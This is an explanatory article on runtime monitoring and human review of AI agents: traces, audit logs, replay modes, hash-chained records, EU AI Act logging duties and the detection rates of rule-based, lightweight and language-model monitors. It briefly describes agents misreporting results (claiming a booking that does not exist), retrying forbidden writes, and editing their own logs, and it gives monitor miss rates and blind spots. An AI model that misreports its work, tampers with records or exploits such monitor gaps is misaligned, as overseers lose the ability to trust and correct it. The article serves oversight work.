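# Runtime monitoring and human review of AI agents with replayable audit logs

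## Agent runs, their records and what replay means

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means watching what it does while it works, so that a program or a person can step in before a mistake spreads. Human review means a person reads what the agent did, during the run or after it. Both depend on the record the agent's software keeps. If the record is complete enough, someone can go back through the run, find the step that went wrong and work out what needs repair. Engineers call this replay, though they use the word for several operations that differ considerably in what they can be used to prove and what damage they can do.

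An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is any function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query, a shell command or a program that sends email. The model produces only text, including its proposed tool calls. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its context (the instructions and the history so far), runs the calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Monitoring an agent also means monitoring both. The harness writes the record, and anything it doesn't capture is usually lost.

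### The agent loop

Coding agents and personal assistants mostly run on the same loop, according to Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write the loop out as an algorithm for their own open-source harness. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: the user's request, standing instructions, earlier messages, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant stored memory.
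2. The model reads the context and returns either a final answer, which ends the run, or one or more proposed tool calls.
3. The harness checks each proposal against a permission policy, which allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for confirmation.
4. The harness executes the calls that passed.
5. The harness adds the results to the context, along with a message for every call it refused, and returns to the second stage until it reaches a fixed limit.

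One pass through this loop is a step. The results of each step become input to the next, so an early misreading can affect everything after it unless the agent rechecks. Jin and colleagues describe a design and report no measurements of how well it works, but their separation of proposing an action from executing it matters for any kind of oversight, because software or a person can still refuse the action before it is executed.

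### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 500 customer accounts to a new price plan and notify the customers, and the job takes 40 steps.

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | The agent reads the terms of the new plan and the account data. |
| 12 | The agent misreads the discount field, taking a percentage for a dollar amount. |
| 13–30 | The agent writes wrong prices to the accounts, in batches. |
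| 31 | The agent sends the first 60 of 500 notices. |
| 32 | A monitor, a program that reads the record as it grows, raises an alert. 440 notices remain unsent. |
| 33–40 | Still to come: more notices and a closing summary. |

The wrong prices look reasonable. A customer on an $80 plan with "10" in the discount field should pay $72, but the agent writes $70. On a $240 plan with the same discount, the price should be $216, but the agent writes $230. Some customers pay too little and others too much, and the billing system accepts every write without an error.

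The run is still open at step 32, and someone has to decide whether to continue, pause or end it. The cause lies twenty steps back, before 18 writes that each did exactly what the agent intended, and the alert does not identify it. The company can restore the old prices if it still has them, but it cannot unsend 60 notices. Whoever checks the run and the repair must understand the price plan, have the authority to stop the job, and decide how many of the 500 accounts to inspect before the repair can be called finished.

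### Application log, trace and audit log

An ordinary application log records the events that developers chose to log, such as a request arriving, account 217 changing, or the database returning no error. This helps explain much of what conventional software does, because an engineer can find the reason for each action in the source code. The reason for an agent's action depends on the context the model received and the text it returned, which an engineer can't recover by reading the harness's code. In the pricing example, the application log would show 18 successful batches of writes and no sign of trouble.

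A trace is the ordered record of one run, with the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, their results and the decisions about permission. Jin and colleagues give each event a kind, a session, a turn, a time and a payload, and they require a fixed order for every executed call:

permission decision ≺ start of the call ≺ completion or failure

where ≺ means "comes before". The rule is useful for spotting holes. If the trace has a start and no ending, nobody can tell from the trace alone whether the action took effect. For the price migration, a good trace would include the raw account data with its "10", the model's output treating that as ten dollars, and each write that followed.

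Even so, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, observes that structured logs preserve the order of events but often leave implicit which evidence supported or influenced which decision. Step 13 may follow step 12 without depending on it. The model's stated reasoning doesn't establish the connection either, since a model may cite a passage it never used, and the survey classes such reasoning as something the model declared. A trace can also differ from the facts. Anthropic separates the transcript, its word for the trace, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation. Anyone repairing the price migration therefore has to check the billing database as well as the trace.

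An audit log is a trace kept as evidence, so it needs protection against later changes and a record of who approved or overrode an action. Developers can often debug without either, but a customer who disputes a bill a year later needs both, because the company that owes the money also holds the record. Wang and colleagues distinguish records that are merely logged from those that are tamper-evident (a later edit leaves a detectable mark) or attested. They found that the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed reported no such protection. Their sample is curated, so stronger systems may exist outside it. Still, their evidence suggests that much of what vendors might sell as an audit trail is an ordinary trace whose reader has to trust its owner.

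### Playback and rerun

Playback reconstructs a run from its recorded responses, without new model or tool calls. When an engineer plays back the price migration, the agent misreads the discount field at step 12 every time. A rerun starts from a recorded point with a live model, which may act differently. If the engineer reruns the migration from just before step 12, the agent might well read the field correctly.

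Playback establishes what happened. A rerun tests what the agent would do now, perhaps with a clearer instruction about discounts. A single rerun is weak evidence, because hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026). A successful rerun does not show that the original failure was a fluke, and certainly not that the trace was wrong.

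Anyone rerunning an agent must also choose whether its tools run live or return recorded results, and similar terms can refer to opposite choices. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), "mock" replay gives recorded tool results to a live model. In *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, "mocked" replay supplied recorded model responses but let the tool calls go out to the real environment. In a test of ten recorded scenarios, no replay made a live model call, but only two ran to completion. In a follow-up replay meant to trace the cause, the program received the stored model response and also tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the record. A replay like that of steps 13 to 31 would write the wrong prices again and send 60 customers a second notice. Another paper on the same system, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes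 the mocked mode as supplying recorded results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Whether a mocked replay repeats real actions may therefore depend on the version and the kind of tool.

Recorded tool results cover only the calls the agent made in the original run, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) asks for an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record. In the pricing case, this would come up almost at once, because an agent that reads the discount correctly will try to write prices that are not in the old trace.

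Mixing recorded and live parts can be useful for testing new code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which calls come from the record and which run live with new code. For all six recorded failures, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. When Chawla and Koul deliberately broke the repaired tools, the mixed tests caught every change that let the unsafe action through, while tests that took every response from the record caught none. The trial was small, with six failures and simulated model calls, but tests that take every response from the record can't catch faults in new code because they never run it.

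| Name of the operation | Model responses | Tool results |
|---|---|---|
| "Narrate" in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* | recorded | recorded |
| "Mock" in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* | live | recorded |
| "Mocked" in *NovaFabric*, as tested | recorded | live |
| "Cut-point replay" in Chawla and Koul | chosen by the tester | chosen by the tester |
| "Live rerun" in *Replayable Financial Agents* | live | live |

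Only the first row is playback in the strict sense.

There is a neat argument that a good log makes all of this easy. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes an append-only log of events as the source of truth, from which software derives the agent's state. If *e*ₖ is the *k*th event and *S*ₖ the state after it, then

*S*ₖ = evolve(*S*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

and the same log always yields the same state, provided that the function "evolve" depends on nothing else. To branch off at event *k*, the software copies the log up to that point and carries on from there. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, tests these claims against the system that the earlier paper introduced, and qualifies them. "Replay" there splits into seven separate claims, among them that the events match, that the derived state matches, that code can run again with no live calls, and that the outside world matches the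 record.

Being able to reconstruct a run up to some point does not guarantee that an agent can safely restart there. A copy of the price migration's log up to step 30 contains no notices, yet 60 customers have already received them. In 5,540 public logs, Nakajima found that software could rebuild the state at all 317,296 possible cutting points. But 36,251 of those cuts, about 11%, fell between a request to the model and its answer, and gave no sound basis for continuing. Another 120,969 allowed continuation only if the harness reused the recorded results instead of repeating the calls.

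### Four moments of use

Before an action, the harness has the proposed call and the trace so far, and can still prevent the effect. Jin and colleagues describe a customer support agent whose host lets it send a reply only if the call carries a confidence value, supplied by the model, of at least 0.9. Such a rule would do little about the price migration if the agent were as confident in its misreading as in a correct one. A check that compared the proposed price with the account data from the earlier steps might have caught the error.

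During the run, a monitor can check several steps together and detect problems that don't show in any single call, such as discounts with no consistent relation to the old prices. It may then warn the agent, or the harness may refuse an action or suspend the run. An alert is useful here only if it arrives while there is still something to prevent, which at step 32 means 440 notices.

People need the trace quickly just after a failure, while the agent's context and the affected systems are still much as the agent left them. Software also uses the record then. In durable execution, the pattern that Prakash describes, the runtime stores the result of each step that touches the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds the state from the record. This protects a job against a server crash but not against a bad decision, and one section of Prakash's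 article is headed "Durable is not the same as correct". If the server had crashed at step 20, durable execution would have restored the agent with its misreading, and the agent would have kept writing wrong prices.

An auditor or a customer's lawyer who had nothing to do with the run may read its record long afterwards. By then the company may have retired the model and changed the billing data many times, so a faithful rerun is probably impossible and the reader can only play back the record. Playback works only if someone decided, at the time of the run, to keep the raw account data that the agent read before step 12.

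### Why longer runs raise the stakes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in interactive sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some companies now report much longer runs. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising group says that coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. The duration is plausible, but the claim about mistakes comes with no figures, and it is hard to see how anyone would know without reviewing the work.

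Longer runs have more chances to go wrong. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 40-step run would contain at least one about 33% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), and a 400-step run about 98% of the time. Real errors are not independent and agents correct some of their own, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how risk changes with length.

Agents have also gained more power to change things. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A read-only agent that misunderstands a discount field will write a wrong summary, but one with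 write access and a mailing tool can reprice every account on the list before a person has checked any of them.

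## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

Nobody knows during the price migration which details an engineer or a customer's lawyer will ask for later, so a workable rule is to save every value that the harness cannot recompute. If the harness numbers the batches from 1 to 18, it doesn't need to save those numbers, because its code will produce them again in a replay. The model's answers, the contents of the billing database and the time of day come from outside that code, so the harness has to save them during the run.

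| What to record | In the price migration | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every full model request and response | The context with "10" in the discount field, and the answer that took it for dollars | Nobody can tell bad data from a misreading of good data |
| Tool arguments, results and errors | Each price sent to the billing database, and the reply | Playback stops at the first tool call |
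| Outside inputs | A message from a manager during the run | The agent seems to change course for no reason |
| Clock readings and random numbers | The date that decides whether a discount has expired | The same code may take another branch |
| Scheduling | Which of two parallel calls finished first | The model may see the results in another order |
| Configuration | Instructions, model version, settings, tool versions, the harness's code | A rerun tests a different system |
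| Permission decisions | The rule or person that let the 18 writes through, and any refusals | Nobody can say who allowed the damage |

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, recommend fixing the prompt, model version, inference parameters, tool configuration and permissions before the run starts. The harness should also record what it sent, which can differ from what its developers think it sent. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, requests to Anthropic's models left out the temperature setting, but the logs recorded it as zero. When the software found no valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs do not distinguish those defaults from real answers. The software also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had varied between trials, putting empty lists where the tool outputs belonged,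 even though someone reviewing those cases would have wanted to see the outputs.

The log should also include refused actions, even though they had no effect on the outside world. If it records only successful calls, an agent that tried a forbidden write three times before finding an allowed one looks harmless. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a recorder that saves each refused action with its kind and a hash of its content, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data does.

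### Two entries from the price migration

*The Log is the Agent* gives each event an identifier, a type, a payload, an actor, a time and a pointer to the event that triggered it. In roughly that form, the model's answer at step 12 and the first wrong write at step 13 might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "evt_058",
  "type": "llm.responded",
  "actor": "pricing-agent",
  "caused_by": "evt_057",
  "time": "2026-09-14T09:12:31Z",
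  "payload": {
    "step": 12,
    "request_hash": "7be1c04a...",
    "text": "Discount is in dollars. New price = list price - discount.",
    "proposed_call": {
      "tool": "preview_prices",
      "rule": "list_price - discount"
    }
  }
}
{
  "id": "evt_066",
  "type": "tool.responded",
  "actor": "billing-database",
  "caused_by": "evt_065",
  "time": "2026-09-14T09:12:40Z",
  "payload": {
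    "step": 13,
    "tool": "update_prices",
    "arguments": {
      "batch": 1,
      "prices": {"account_1": 70, "account_2": 230, "...": "..."}
    },
    "permission": "evt_064",
    "result": "28 rows updated"
  }
}
```

An engineer can start from the wrong $70 and follow the pointers back to the start of the call, the permission decision, the model's proposal, and finally the request, which already contained the wrong rule. The pointers record what triggered each event, but not which evidence the model relied on.

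The harness must also keep the full request from which "request_hash" was computed. A hash can be used to detect that a request has changed, but nobody can recover the text from it, so a log containing only hashes would not show the raw "10".

### Event sourcing and playback by request hash

In event sourcing, software derives its current state from an append-only log, as a bank can work out a balance from deposits and withdrawals. When someone corrects a balance from $70 to $72, the software adds the correction as a new event and keeps the $70 on record.

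The method adds computation and maintenance work. ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent*, cannot yet start from a saved midpoint, so it has to process even a million-event log from the beginning. Developers who change the format of an event also have to keep the old entries readable.

Rebuilding state needs no model, because the log already contains the effects of the model's answers. Running the agent's code again is harder, since that code will ask for those answers. ActiveGraph handles this with request hashes:

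1. During the original run, the software puts each model request into a standard form and hashes all of it: the system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
2. It stores the response under that key.
3. During playback, the code builds its requests again and the software hashes them again.
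4. If a key matches, the software returns the stored response and makes no call.

When a request matches no recorded event, the result depends on the mode. In permissive mode, the software makes a fresh call and adds the result as a new event. For example, if an engineer adds "discounts are percentages" to the agent's instructions, every request that includes the new sentence has a new hash. From the first such request on, the model answers live, so the software is rerunning the agent instead of replaying the recorded run.

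In strict mode, ActiveGraph runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. This mode also enforces the rule that developers' code may read the clock, draw random numbers or contact outside systems only through the recorder. ActiveGraph does not check for violations in advance, so code that reads the clock directly will work the first time and pass in permissive mode, and only a strict playback will expose it. A strict playback that passes shows that the code reproduces the recorded log from the recorded model responses, but not that the model would give the same responses again.

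ActiveGraph's demonstration run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced byte-identical logs. All the responses came from prepared files, so the runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how a live agent behaves.

Matching by content alone fails when the same request has two right answers. Suppose the agent reads account 1 before the write and again afterwards. The requests are identical, but the first answer should be $80 and the second $70. A key made only of the tool's name and arguments can hold only one of them. Syed and Silaghi avoid this by hashing each step together with the identifier of the step before it, so the same call at a different point in the run gets a different key. In their tests, a store keyed on arguments alone produced 930 matches between steps with different histories. Their strict replay made no outside calls in 155 trials.

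### Four conditions for a faithful replay

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample*, built a recorder called SymTrace for systems in which several agents work together. It replays a failed run up to a chosen step and then continues live. They state four conditions for the replayed part to be faithful:

1. The task, the starting state, the program code and the configuration stay fixed.
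2. Given the same state, input and recorded result, the system's own code always makes the same next move.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. The replayer returns a recorded result only after it has checked the call's position and content against the record. It separately checks each rebuilt step by its hash.

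The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replayer doesn't call it before the chosen step. But replaying a recorded result doesn't repeat the original action's effects on outside systems. After a recorded "28 rows updated", the agent continues as if it had changed the prices, even though the database is unchanged. If an engineer replays steps 13 to 30 and goes live at step 31, the agent will send notices about prices that the test database doesn't contain, unless someone has restored the database to match.

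Luan and colleagues tested the method on 536 failed runs of web tasks. The same failure recurred in 68.0% of attempts when they restarted a task from scratch, and in 80.8% when they replayed the run up to the failing step and then continued live. Every replayed step matched its record exactly, so when a failure did not recur, the cause was largely something that happened after the replay ended. In one such case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the later one with an error code for too many requests. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit of its judgments found a confirmed error rate of about 3%.

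The benefit grew with the number of steps replayed. In 71% of the cases, the failing step came so early that only two or three steps could be reused, and the gain over a restart was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more reused steps, the gain was about 26 points. The price migration, with eleven sound steps before the misreading, is closer to the second group.

### Why a hosted model may not repeat itself at temperature 0

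Luan and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0. They repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Changes in the web pages may account for some of these failures, but temperature 0 clearly did not make the agents repeatable.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the token (a word or part of one) with the highest score, so identical scores would produce identical text. But computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the scores. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.1) − 1000 gives 0, while (1000 − 1000) + 0.1 gives 0.1. Providers group requests from many customers into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so other customers' traffic can alter the last digits of a score. This usually doesn't affect which token is picked. When two tokens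 are almost tied, though, the software may pick a different one, and the model then generates the rest of the text from that choice.

A model's name may not identify the version that ran, either. Luan and colleagues recorded the name they requested but had no confirmation of which version the provider's servers ran. Some current models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay*. That paper describes software that changes a step and reruns the later ones to find the cause of a failure, so it depends on knowing how closely a replay follows the original. Because a hosted model may not repeat its output, it reports an action-match rate, which is how often the replayed action matches the recorded one. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

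A high match rate for single actions can still mean a low match rate for whole runs. If each action had an independent 95% chance of matching, all 40 steps of the price migration would match only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

The rate also depends on what counts as the same action. In one set of trials in *Replayable Financial Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handled each synthetic data error three times. It reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order every time in only 26%. Comparing only the tools' names would miss the fault in the price migration, because writing $70 and writing $72 are both calls to "update_prices", so a useful rate for that job has to be based on the arguments as well.

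### How many replays pass depends on the check

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of check matters. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, a music service and email. They took all 71 failed runs from a set of 147 archived runs and reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. They replayed each run in two ways, one with the archive's declared settings and the other with an extra reset of the random-number generator before every interaction. They accepted a replay only if it matched the original in two separate attempts.

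| What had to match | Declared settings | With the extra resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 (59%) | 68 of 71 (96%) |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 (93%) | 70 of 71 (99%) |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 (99%) | 70 of 71 (99%) |

So the same replays look mediocre or almost perfect, depending on the check. Most of the gap came from harmless differences in printed text. With the declared settings, 25 of the 29 rejections occurred because the expiry time of a login token printed differently. Of those 25 replays, 24 still reached the same database state and one ran out of time. The other four rejected replays printed the same text and got the same verdict, but left different data in the phone app. Matching the verdict was easy, since every original run had failed and a replay only had to fail with the same test counts.

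Two replays could pass even the strictest check and still differ later. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed it under both methods and added a command asking an app to send a password reset code. The replies were identical, but the apps stored different data because the random-number generators were in different positions. When Liu and Lu set the generators to the same position, the difference disappeared.

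With the declared settings, 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens, but with the resets they had produced the same token 20 times. The printed output looked the same because the agent's program printed only the first token. The difference had a more serious effect in a second test on the same run, in which Liu and Lu logged out the latest token and then tried to use the first one. In one replay the first token still worked and the program added an entry to a playlist, while in the other the app refused access.

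This was one run, chosen because it was informative, on an old version of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The problem matters to an engineer who wants the agent to continue from the replayed point, because the next command may depend on something that nobody compared. An auditor who only wants to know what the agent did could ignore it.

### What cut-point replay adds

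Chawla and Koul's Chronicle turns a recorded failure into a reusable test. For the price migration, the test would take the model's misreading from the record and run a new version of the price-writing tool live in a test environment. If the new tool recomputes each price from the raw account data and rejects the $70, the test passes. The test doesn't call the model, so the team can run it after every change to the code.

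Chronicle numbers the calls under each name and matches them to recorded responses during replay, so the third call gets the third response. If changed code makes an extra call or skips one, the test stops with an error. This check doesn't detect reordered calls if the total stays the same, and a call that the developers forgot to mark for recording runs live without warning. Chronicle also can't record parallel tool calls.

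Each recording covers only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of them, mostly because, on the recorded input, the changed code either never ran or produced the same decision as before. For example, a test made from an $80 account with a 10% discount won't show what the tool does with an empty discount field.

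### Storage, delay and private data

Chronicle added a median of 23 microseconds per recorded call and stored at most 1.44 kilobytes. Calls to a small model on a laptop took 3,136 milliseconds on average with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within normal variation. Those calls were short, however, and the 23 microseconds covers only recording in memory. A harness that waits for a distant server to confirm each entry will be slower. The wait may be worth it for writes to a billing database, because a crash before the final log entry leaves a record that the write started but not that it finished. Syed and Silaghi admit that their own system can't settle such cases.

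Long runs take up more space than one would estimate from the Chronicle figure, because each model request repeats the history so far. Suppose each of the 40 steps in the price migration adds 8 kilobytes of text. Saving every request in full would take 8 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) kilobytes, or about 6.6 megabytes, while saving each new piece once would take 320 kilobytes. At 400 steps, the totals would be about 640 megabytes and 3.2 megabytes. Real savings depend on the database. When Syed and Silaghi stored repeated content only once, the space per step fell to 25% of its former size with one database but only to 96% with another.

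The larger problem is that recordings contain sensitive data. A full record of the price migration includes the names, addresses and prices of 500 customers, and perhaps a password that a tool returned by mistake. Chronicle removes secrets before it writes anything to disk, which is much safer than removing them later, when backups and copies may already exist. But every removal makes the run harder to replay. If the recorder replaces a customer's name with a placeholder before it hashes a request, the replayer has to make exactly the same replacement or the hashes won't match. And a filter that strips all billing data would remove the one field that explains the failure. Someone has to decide field by field, before the run, what to remove, and restrict who may read the recording.

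### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run shell commands can edit any file its account may write to. If that includes the log, the agent can damage it on purpose or by accident while tidying a folder. Mandl and colleagues deny their coding agent write access to the tests used to judge its work, and the same reasoning applies to the log. The harness should write the log from a separate process, to storage the agent has no password for.

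Every call the agent makes must also go through the recorder. When Syed and Silaghi deliberately recorded only model calls in one test, all 120 tool events were missing from the record. When they recorded only tool calls, 240 model events were missing, and in both cases the remaining entries would have looked normal.

Hash chaining makes later edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's position, its content and the hash before it:

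*h*ᵢ = H(*i*, *entry*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes the $70 at step 13 to $72 to hide the mistake, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The last one no longer agrees with the copy that an auditor holds. Syed and Silaghi altered sealed records in 1,470 ways that changed their meaning, and their checks detected all of them. The checks raised no alarm over 120 permitted edits to fields outside the seal.

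The auditor needs a separate copy of the last hash because a person who controls the whole store can change an entry, recompute every later hash and produce a chain that looks valid. The copy has to be somewhere that person cannot write, preferably under another administrator. It also has to go there early, because the company can edit the log until it hands over the hash.

Even a well-kept chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the hash left the company's control. It can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded every call. If the billing database returned "28 rows updated" after updating none, the chain will preserve that false reply.

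### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. That class would generally include an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, but probably not one that changes subscription prices.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes the logs must serve. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. The other two are to help the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

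Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different rule. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide for operators, lists a ten-year retention period for logs of high-risk systems, but the Act's ten-year period applies to technical documentation, under Article 18.

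Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A log alone will not satisfy these duties, because someone who reads it after a run has ended can no longer interrupt that run.

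These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028. Many pages written before the change still give the August 2026 date.

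Article 12 does not mention replay, complete model requests or protection against tampering, so a company could comply with a log that nobody can replay. The minimum storage period is also short. If a bank's agent refused someone a loan and the applicant challenged the decision a year later, the bank might have lawfully deleted the logs.

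## Detecting a failure while the agent is running

A monitor that reads the trace of the price migration as it grows will find no obvious sign of the error, because every tool call returns success. Whether it can still detect the error depends mainly on what it reads. Written rules apply to single actions, lightweight automatic checks catch execution errors, and a language model can read the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps so far. These methods range from checks that take microseconds to a model call at every step, but using more compute doesn't always improve detection.

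### Written rules on single actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their first example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
  Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, the software runs a short function that tests whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the run pauses before any money moves, and the user either approves the transfer or ends the run. A rule can instead end the run at once, carry out a prepared action, or tell the agent's model about the violation and have it plan a different step. Checking a rule takes milliseconds, and anyone can read the rule to see why it fired.

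Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that hand-written rules intercepted over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. They tested the rules with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Summed across the categories, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules fired 333 times, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those is fair, but in a third category, code that leaks information through side channels, the rules fired on only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows how well rules work against risks their writers already have in mind.

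For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules that a language model wrote from examples caught 87% of the coding agent's risky programs.

In the price migration, the company might require approval for any price cut above 20%. A change from $80 to $70 is a cut of 12.5%, and one from $240 to $230 is a cut of about 4%, so neither would need approval. A rule that recomputed each price from the raw discount field would stop the first write. But its author would have to know that discounts are percentages, and someone who had thought of that would probably have put it in the agent's instructions too.

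A rule that checks single actions also can't take earlier ones into account unless the software keeps track of the task. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a gate that blocks steps that are already done, cancelled or still waiting for another step. One large open model completed 38% of simulated procurement projects without an error with only the transcript, 55% with an accurate checklist as well, and 98% with the gate. On another benchmark, where the software had to judge from free text whether it was time to act, enforcing that judgment made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help. A gate like this could reliably stop a second notice to the same customer, because the record of past steps shows whether the first one was sent, but that record doesn't show what "10" means.

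### Cheap checks on execution errors

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a three-layer monitor that makes no model calls. The first layer stops the run at the second malformed or failed tool call. The second logs words of uncertainty in the agent's reasoning but takes no action. The third withholds the final answer if it contains a number that no tool returned. Checking a trace takes a median of 7 microseconds, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time to produce one.

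On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor let 66.5% of the answers through, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that drop came from answering fewer tasks. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 37.1% (0.558 × 0.665), so only about 4 of the 23 points came from picking the right tasks to stop. The first layer was responsible for that gain. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent gave wrong answers on 85% of the tasks that the first layer stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks. For the third layer the figure was 24%, worse than stopping tasks at random, partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for invented figures.

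Even the small advantage disappeared when Gurram checked the agent's answers against correct results. The first scores came from matching words in each answer against a reference text that described the task but didn't contain the answer. Gurram later recomputed the correct results from the simulated tools, which was possible for 475 of the tasks. The monitor had stopped the agent on 186 of these, and the agent had got 100 of those 186 wrong when it ran without the monitor. Stopping the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap is noise between runs, but the revised paper withdraws the earlier claim that the monitor reduces hallucination on every model that calls tools.

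The test used five models from 2024, and the harness did not show them the required format of the tool arguments, which caused malformed calls. When the harness included the format, the first layer fired on only 2.7% of traces. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the check would have even fewer to detect.

The price migration contains none of them. Its failure is a valid call with a wrong value. Gurram also tested that case by replacing one argument with a plausible alternative, such as a different city or patient. The first layer fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without the change, so it could not detect the swap.

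Checks that need little compute work better when they compare the agent's claims with its tool results. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, recomputed the totals that agents stated and checked whether they had made every required call. Together, the two checks caught 96% of the failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor for unusual behaviour caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. When Dubey used the monitor on a different agent model without recalibrating it, it flagged 75% of healthy runs.

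These were mostly small models on tasks with a known list of required calls. The price migration also has such a list, with 500 new prices and 500 notices. An agent that finished the job would pass the check even if every price were wrong, because a plausible wrong value can be detected only by comparing it with an outside reference.

### A language model as monitor

A monitoring language model can compare the meaning of different steps, such as the pricing rule the agent wrote at step 12 and the plan terms it had read earlier. But designers don't always give the monitor the whole trace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, or the tool results,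 which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

To save money, the monitor first gives each action a quick yes-or-no check. Only flagged actions get a second check with written reasoning.

| | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
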